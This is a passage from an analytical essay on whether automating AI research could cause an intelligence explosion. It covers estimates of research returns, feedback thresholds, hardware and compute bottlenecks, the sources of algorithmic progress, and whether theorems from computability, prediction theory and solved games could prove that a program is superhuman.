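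The return is the ratio λ/β, where λ is the elasticity of discoveries to research effort and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Under full automation, *E* equals 1 + λ − β, or 1.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. With Chan and colleagues' starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

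These estimates are shaky. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while economists usually assume a smaller increase because researchers duplicate one another's work. A likely reason is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so λ includes gains that came from compute. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but also give reasons why the true return could be higher. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

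An automated research community would also be very different from the ones in the data. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed as much compute to run as today's systems. Nobody knows whether that many could divide the work usefully, since some problems have to be solved in order. Economists have also tested their growth models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

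Eth and Davidson reply to the objection in the same way in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that the feedback from full automation could outweigh diminishing returns. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much such an explosion would speed up AI progress if it happened. They guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

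In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to several kinds of research, where progress in one helps the others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other research leads to growth without limit within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The result is good evidence against the view that AI must take over nearly every kind of research before growth can become explosive. It is weaker evidence about software alone, because the model also lets higher economic output fund more research.

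### Fast progress below the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same condition by asking what happens to a small unexpected gain in a laboratory's research capability. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the number of people whom one patient infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, the gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain dies away:

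*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how much one more unit of AI capability could raise research productivity. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how much research productivity falls with each unit of progress.

Suppose a unit of capability could raise research productivity by 15 per cent, 60 per cent of that benefit gets through, and each unit of progress makes research 10 per cent less productive. Then *R* is 0.6 × 15 / 10 = 0.9, and the gain dies away. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews so that 80 per cent gets through, *R* rises to 1.2 with the same model. So a laboratory can cross the threshold without reaching any particular level of AI capability. In Cunningham and colleagues' notation, *R* is *u* × *v* / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 1 exactly when *E* does. Their estimates give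 an *R* of about 0.56.

The formula does not include the size of the laboratory, because doubling the number of researchers doubles both the rate of improvement and the rate at which the easy improvements run out. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

Rapid progress is not sufficient evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, because outside inputs can also produce it, and a loop below the threshold multiplies their effect. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs grow steadily and the elasticities stay the same, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − *R*), which is about 2.3 when *R* is 0.56 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. A laboratory could therefore make very rapid progress that would slow down as soon as it stopped adding people and chips.

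Amplification just above the threshold is slow. If *R* is 1.05 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain needs at least seven years to double. This would be very hard to tell from ordinary progress.

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. In the simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, is halfway between today's capability and a fixed limit. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is four fifths of the way to that limit.

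| Highest *R* reached | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates have no value as forecasts, because Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts, one from 2023, and chose the strengths of feedback to illustrate different outcomes. The pattern is more informative. Feedback accumulates, so it shortens the time from AGI to ASI far more than the time to AGI. Even an *R* that never exceeds 0.18 takes 19 years off the time from AGI to ASI. In the third row, *R* is above 1 only for a while and falls below it well before AGI, but the time to AGI is still little more than half what it would be without feedback.

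A group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose that one unit of gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further gain there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has an *R* of 0.7, so its gains would die away, but together they have an *R* of 1.1, so their gains would grow. Estimates based on a single laboratory could therefore miss self-amplification across the industry.

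### The time round the loop

An improvement helps with later research only after it reaches a system that does research. Burtsev shows that this delay limits the speed of amplification, however many researchers a laboratory has. With an *R* of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small gain can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle, so doubling takes nearly two years. A laboratory can go faster only by raising *R* or shortening the cycle. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although a laboratory can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one.

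The equation behind the table of doublings leaves out this delay. At an *E* of 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. But the eleventh would take three months, about as long as a training run. If every improvement needed a new run, each run after that would have to produce more than one doubling to keep up with the equation's predictions.

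Ord shows that modelling AI progress as separate generations, rather than as continuous growth, greatly changes the result. Suppose that each generation of AI adds the square of its own efficiency, so that efficiency goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. A continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity in the time that the first generation takes. The sequence of generations grows very fast, but efficiency is still finite after any finite number of them. Efficiency can grow without limit in finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, so generations must keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the total keeps growing without bound.

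Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the cycle could get shorter as AI improves. Ord accepts that this could happen for a while but expects every kind of cycle to have a minimum length. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the model stays the same. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to show results, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

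Ord therefore considers it particularly plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over research and the cycles shorten, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate once they can shorten no further. Eventually it would level off near some limit. This could compress many years of progress into a few, though it would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense some economists use.

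### Growth spurts and narrow gains

The elasticities may change, so an *E* above 1 today does not guarantee that acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could cause growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of calculation, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Even if progress on that part kept accelerating, overall efficiency would never quite double.

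A spurt can also end because a part has little room for improvement. If a model's kernels already run at half their maximum speed, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made progress at first, but it roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Further spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements. This result comes from one task and a single agent run, but it is what we would expect if agents found the easy improvements and then ran out of them.

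Burtsev's model has the same feature on a larger scale. As a line of research approaches its limit, the hardening rate rises and *R* drops below 1. A new architecture or theoretical advance can move the limit and start another period of amplification. How long acceleration lasts would then depend on whether AI systems can make such advances themselves. AI4AI-Bench provides only modest evidence that they can.

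Acceleration can also be narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. A model might keep getting better at writing training code without improving much at running a business or treating patients. In the analysis of Cunningham and colleagues, broad capability accelerates only if *E* remains above 1 after correcting for changes in how much efficiency benefits broad capability. Suppose *E* is 1.2, but every 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.3 per cent less useful for broad capability. The corrected figure is 0.9, so progress in broad capability would slow down even as algorithms improved faster and faster.

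A system could become superhuman at many checkable problems while experts still outperform it elsewhere, because models learn most easily where a program can check their answers. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make systems with current designs and training methods good at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly. The need to learn some facts about the world by observation would also remain a limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it mainly in software, mathematics, games and similar fields.

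However, the gap might not last. A system that is good only at improving algorithms could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning from its work after training ends. Either would help most in fields where data are scarce and feedback is slow.

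## What would more and faster hardware add?

AI laboratories buy more chips every year as their software improves, chipmakers improve the chips, and AI systems already help to design them. These hardware gains could keep AI progress accelerating even if software gains alone would die away, but only as fast as factories can make the chips. It is harder to tell whether a software loop needs extra hardware, because the laboratories' compute has grown throughout the period for which there are data.

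### The speed argument

According to Genewein and colleagues, in 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff became the first to discuss growth without limit in finite time from AI self-improvement. The simplest version, which Yudkowsky popularised in the 1990s, is the speed explosion that Chalmers describes. If chip designers are programs running on their own chips, and each doubling of speed takes two years of their own time, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 calendar years in total.

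The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but it does not depend heavily on this. If each doubling takes *g* times as much work as the last, the total is

2 / (1 − *g*/2) years

as long as *g* is below 2. Bloom's finding that doubling chip density came to need 18 times as many researchers, over about 20 doublings, implies a *g* of about 1.16. The total would then be just under five years instead of four.

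A more serious problem is that chip designers must also wait for factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but that printing as many AI chips as already exist takes about a year. If that adds a year to every doubling, the doublings take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and so on. Ten doublings take 14 years, and none takes less than a year. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or doubled every 20 months. So even infinitely fast designers would improve hardware less than twice as quickly as people have, unless they could fit more than one doubling into each generation of chips.

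The argument also assumes that better chips make each researcher think faster. For about 20 years, chips have improved mainly by doing more calculations at once. That allows more researchers to run at the same time, but doesn't necessarily make each one faster, and extra researchers help less with problems that have to be solved in order.

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that greater speed is not the same as greater intelligence. If a mind and everything around it ran twice as fast, the mind would make exactly the same decisions. It benefits only when it speeds up relative to its surroundings, because it can then think longer before each decision, like a chess engine with more time per move. Even then, as in Sunehag's accounting, the next improvement takes as much work as before, so there is no recursive gain. Faster chips can still lead to greater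 intelligence, because a laboratory can use them to train a more capable model.

### Three loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better processes for making them. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories and more chips.

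| Loop | Main delay | Chance it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 10<sup>13</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new chip into large-scale production | About 65% | About 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10<sup>5</sup>-fold on Earth |

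Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90 per cent when chip production is added. These percentages are judgements, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. There are fairly good reasons to think the slower hardware loops are more likely to accelerate than software. Historically, the return to research has been about 5 in hardware, higher than most estimates for software. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes the loop over the threshold for acceleration.

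They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI laboratories own the data about their own work and can test most ideas on a computer. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from one specialist to another and never reaches those laboratories, and many experiments need physical equipment. Automating production would also require capable robots. If this order is right, AI could do nearly all the software research for a long period while people still make the chips.

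### What AI has done in chip design

Google has used AI to lay out its AI chips, called TPUs, for several years. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a program, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error to position a chip's components. It produced a layout in under six hours, while engineers took weeks or months. For Trillium, a TPU announced in 2024, Google reported that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks with an average of 6.2 per cent less wiring than its engineers' layouts. Engineers still decided what the chip should do, designed the blocks and checked the result. Shorter wires save power and time, but the chip's speed does not increase in proportion to the reduction in wiring.

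Other researchers dispute how much of an advance AlphaChip was. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that existing tools often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the program's initial training on other chips and used far less compute. The dispute is about how AlphaChip compares with other software, so it casts little doubt on Google's use of the layouts in real chips.

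AlphaEvolve, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, also found unnecessary bits in a TPU's arithmetic circuit. Google's engineers confirmed that the simplified circuit still worked and planned to use it in a later chip. AlphaEvolve's largest contribution to hardware was probably a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. At Google's scale, that is a lot of chips, but ordinary hardware progress, at 1.5-fold a year, provides the same gain in about six days.

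All these tasks can be scored automatically, for example by wire length or the number of idle machines. AI has contributed to the parts of chip design that most resemble software, and these results are little evidence that it could run the whole chip technology loop.

### Could a shortage of experiments stop the software loop?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

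How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. If the two start out equally important and compute stays fixed, total research effort grows as follows:

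| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means limited compute would do little to slow the software loop. When they replaced total compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of the largest current models, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is effectively zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

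The results differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at that size became more expensive. Neither estimate is reliable, because they rest on only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A different constant fraction would not change the result, but a fraction that varied over time could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

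An elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 is a common compromise. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses such a model, with software progress proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Under full automation with fixed compute, only the labour part grows. Putting the 0.55 exponent into Chan and colleagues' formula lowers *E*, the total elasticity that must exceed 1 for progress to feed on itself, from 1.39 to 1 + 0.55 × 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.76. A moderate dependence on experiments is therefore enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown.

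Better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments. In AI4AI-Bench, one agent made its tests about 500 times as fast. If AI researchers could do this routinely, the first estimate would be closer to the truth. But some ideas show their value only in a large model, so small tests of them can be misleading.

Recent experience at Anthropic does not settle what more hardware would add. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a laboratory with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy them more experimental compute, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than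 half. If so, Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck by continuing to buy enough chips.

People can be the scarce input too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that *L* human researchers could achieve with unlimited compute when AI can do a fraction α of the tasks in research:

*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−*s*)</sup>

Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the formula applies when *s* is below 1. If *s* is 0.5, automating 90 per cent of the tasks lets research go at most 100 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent lets it go at most 10,000 times as fast. However much hardware is added, these limits rise only if AI can do more of the remaining tasks.

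### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips should expect less progress. How much less depends on where the past gains came from.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features saved less than half the compute, and all of them together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Other improvements described in the literature might add another factor of ten, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

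The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to several hundredfold at 2023 compute levels. Together with a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the transformer accounts for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These projections go far beyond the experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million weights, but the gap clearly widened with compute in the experiments too.

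Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but probably not by much. Laboratories are likely to compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms, which already include the transformer. In Davidson's invented example, a company uses three times as much compute as the year before, and its new algorithms appear three times as efficient but would be only 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, this would lower the return to research from 1 to 0.83. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether a correction of this size is realistic, but a laboratory could find out by training small models with its newest algorithms.

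Efficiency has also improved at a fixed, small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the usual estimate of threefold, as expected if some algorithms help only at larger scale, but still faster than hardware has improved. Most of the gain came from better data, so a software loop would also have to improve the data.

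### How much of recent progress came from compute?

Genewein and colleagues divide the yearly growth of effective compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) into three factors. Compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold as chips improve, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute 45 per cent of the growth, spending 38 per cent and better chips only 17 per cent.

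The estimate for algorithms may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare 179 models across 38 benchmarks, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold a year. That rate would raise the share from algorithms to 58 per cent.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. According to Anthropic's latest figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2022. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since then, the largest models of 2026 would have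 used more than 10<sup>27</sup>.

"Most" may leave out the largest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement would still be true if its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

Improvements made after a model's initial training also matter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning on practice tasks.

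Hardware still matters, because dividing progress this way counts only the compute that trains the final model. Laboratories also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Some of the progress in algorithms is therefore due to the chips on which researchers tested them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

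### Revenue, chip supply and power

Better models bring laboratories more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this economic loop is already operating at individual companies.

Their model adds the strength of this loop to that of the software loop, for which their figures gave 0.56, or about 0.19 if AI makes only human labour more productive. Suppose that 1 per cent more training compute raises revenue by *p* per cent, that spending on compute rises in step with revenue, and that compute makes up two thirds of research effort. With a return to research of 1, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

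0.56 + *p* + 0.67*p* > 1

which holds when *p* is above about 0.27. Starting from 0.19 instead, *p* would have to exceed about 0.49. In other words, doubling training compute would have to raise revenue by roughly 20 to 40 per cent. That does not seem a very demanding requirement, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

The calculation gives no dates. This loop is much slower than the software loop, and it works better for one company than for the whole industry, because a laboratory with more revenue can outbid its rivals for chips. But when every laboratory has more revenue, they mostly bid up the price until someone builds more factories, which takes years.

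The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. Growth this fast cannot continue for long. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows nearly a hundredfold in five years, so an industry that began by spending 1 per cent of the world's output would then need almost all of it. Electricity is a similar problem. If total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, they would need about 70 times as much power after five years.

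AI could relax these limits by making the economy grow faster, but new power stations and factories would still take time to build. If spending on chips stopped growing while the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly, because laboratories would have fewer new chips for experiments.

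## Could examining a program prove that it is superhuman?

A proof about a program's code could establish what the program can do before anyone tests it. Such proofs exist for some games, showing that certain programs cannot lose. Nobody has a comparable proof for a trained network on open-ended work. The theorems from the theory of computation that some writers cite to argue that one is impossible are correct, but they rule out much less. A greater obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of success.

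### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program's answers have a given property. This holds for every property that some programs' answers have and others' lack.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If a procedure could decide whether any given program plays superhuman chess, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T, ignores the result, and then plays like the strongest engine available. The new program plays superhuman chess if T stops, and never makes a move if T does not, so deciding whether it plays superhuman chess would also decide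 whether T stops. No such procedure can therefore exist. Much the same construction works for other properties of a program's answers.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general procedure can decide whether a program will do harm. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms people. They add that, because of Rice's theorem, "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

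Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how long it takes. Two programs can give the same answers even though one takes a second and the other a century. If only the fast one counts as intelligent, then intelligence depends on speed as well as answers, and the theorem does not apply. Fox thinks superintelligence very likely depends on speed too, since outperforming people at everything includes bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game.

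If the program that runs T has two hours on its chess clock and T is still running when the time is up, the program loses. An examiner therefore never has to wait more than two hours to find out whether it will move.

Fox claims only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether such traits are decidable. A time limit alone does not guarantee decidability if a task has infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a program that adds two numbers could first run T for as many steps as the longer number has digits, and give a wrong sum if T has stopped by then. It would always answer quickly, but its sums would all be right only if T never stops. Limiting the size of the inputs as well removes this difficulty. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that when both the running time and the number of possible states are limited, one can settle any question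 about a program's behaviour by trying every case.

Trying every input is rarely practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token inputs. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), proving a claim about all inputs may require trying each one if the model is treated as a black box. A shorter proof has to use some structure in the inputs or the model.

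Alfonseca and colleagues' argument also has a simpler weakness. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, we can prove that a program that only prints "hello" will halt, although no procedure solves the halting problem in general. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest that developers take advantage of this by building AI systems from operations they have already proved to behave as intended.

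Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such methods could help, because they work only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as input. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns the difficulty of describing the world mathematically, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

### Legg's theorems

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) found a limit that does apply to individual programs. The limit concerns predictors, which are programs that read the start of a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how much time and data that takes.

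For every predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. Random guessing does not help much, because the program can always write the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

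It follows that powerful predictors must be complex. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits, the sequence built to make it fail must have complexity above *n*, or the predictor would learn it. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least *n* minus a constant. Legg also shows that such predictors exist for every *n*, and that some need only slightly more than *n* bits.

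Beyond some value of *n*, however, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Given a set of axioms that proves only true statements, we could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can do this, and then prints that predictor. The program is short because it contains only the axioms, the search instructions and the number *n*. If it printed a predictor, the program would be a short description of that predictor. But no predictor with this ability has a short description when *n* is large, so no such proof exists.

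For example, suppose the search program takes 900 bits, plus 18 to write down *n* = 1,000, and the constant in the previous theorem is 50. The search program would describe in 918 bits a predictor with a complexity of at least 950, which is impossible. Legg estimates that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as 125 characters of text.

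Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". AI development has become largely experimental, but probably not because of these theorems, which rely on sequences that take extremely long to compute. In the same paper, Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first *n* digits take fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. For 100 digits, the limit is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A program that can be described in a few lines has therefore been proved to have great predictive power.

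That predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps and predicts using one that matches the digits so far, which takes up to about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps after 100 digits. Real systems should be judged by how well they predict with limited compute. Legg's result that powerful predictors must be complex also holds for measures of complexity that include time, but the unprovability theorem does not establish what can be proved when both the sequences and the predictor have realistic limits. Legg acknowledges that this case would be much harder to analyse.

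Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is also far more than superhuman capability requires. A system could forecast better than any person while failing on infinitely many sequences that nobody will ever encounter. A more likely reason researchers rely on experiments is that nobody can model training accurately enough to prove that a change will help, which is also what makes a Gödel machine impractical.

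### Games that programs provably cannot lose

Proofs of superiority come closest to success in games. The chess engine's table-builder can work backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
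3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

If the table also records the number of moves to checkmate, a separate program can check every entry against the entries one move away. If they all agree, that proves the table is correct, however it was made. The winning moves can look strange to people, and *Learning to Play* describes some correct lines of endgame play as counterintuitive and highly "artificial".

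In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof connects the starting position to a table of all positions with up to ten pieces. They did not have to examine every position, because a proof that one side can avoid losing needs only one good move for each of that side's turns, though it must cover every reply by the opponent. If both players always had ten moves to choose from, a game of 20 turns could go in 10<sup>20</sup> ways, but the proof would need to cover only 10<sup>10</sup> of them.

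Schaeffer's group found a perfect strategy for checkers from the starting position, which *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) calls a weak solution. A strong solution would give perfect play from every position that can arise. *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports a weak solution of Othello, also a draw with perfect play, and speculates that chess could be next. But a complete table for chess would cover about 10<sup>47</sup> positions, and a billion computers that each handled a billion positions a second would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> years to compute it.

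Even a proof that a program plays perfectly does not prove that it is superhuman, because the proof does not show how well humans play. A perfect program at noughts and crosses is no better than a careful child. Showing that a perfect checkers program is superhuman also requires evidence, from watching the best human players, that they make mistakes. A program that never loses might even do worse in a tournament than a human champion. Many drawn positions are much easier for one side to play, and a champion will try to reach them, while a program that treats all draws alike may let a weaker opponent draw.

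These proofs work because a board game has a finite number of positions and a complete set of rules that determine the result of every finished game. Most valuable work can't be specified this completely. For example, nobody can list every condition in which a patient might arrive at a hospital, and people disagree about whether a book is good or a company is well run. A proof about such work would have to start from a simplified model of the task, and it would guarantee success only to the extent that the model was accurate.

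### Who checks the checker?

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a chess program whose justification for giving up its queen is that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The justification has to cover every defence. If the opponent has three possible replies on each of 11 turns, there are 177,147 lines to check, and with thirty replies there are more than 10<sup>16</sup>. The proof that checkers is a draw, which took hundreds of computers more than a decade, is also too long for anyone to check by eye. However, a person can check the whole proof in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013), which covers chess on a five-by-five board.

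Long proofs therefore need a program to check them, and that program may itself have faults. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that this leads to an endless regress in which each verifier needs another to check it, so nobody can be completely certain that a proof is correct. He concludes that AI is unverifiable, partly because an AI system can act as a verifier.

The premise is right, but the conclusion is misleading, because the same argument would imply that a pocket calculator can't be verified. The likelihood of an undetected error is what matters. Yampolskiy accepts that repeated checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

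The regress is less serious because a verifier can be far simpler, and so easier to trust, than the system it checks. A proof assistant relies on a small core program, its kernel, to check each step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so there is no need to trust the language model that proposes them. Someone can also write a second kernel independently. If each kernel missed one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. In practice some mistakes are related, for instance when two programmers misread the same rule.

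The risk of proving the wrong theorem also remains. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned that a piece of his code might contain bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

### What verifiers can certify about a trained network

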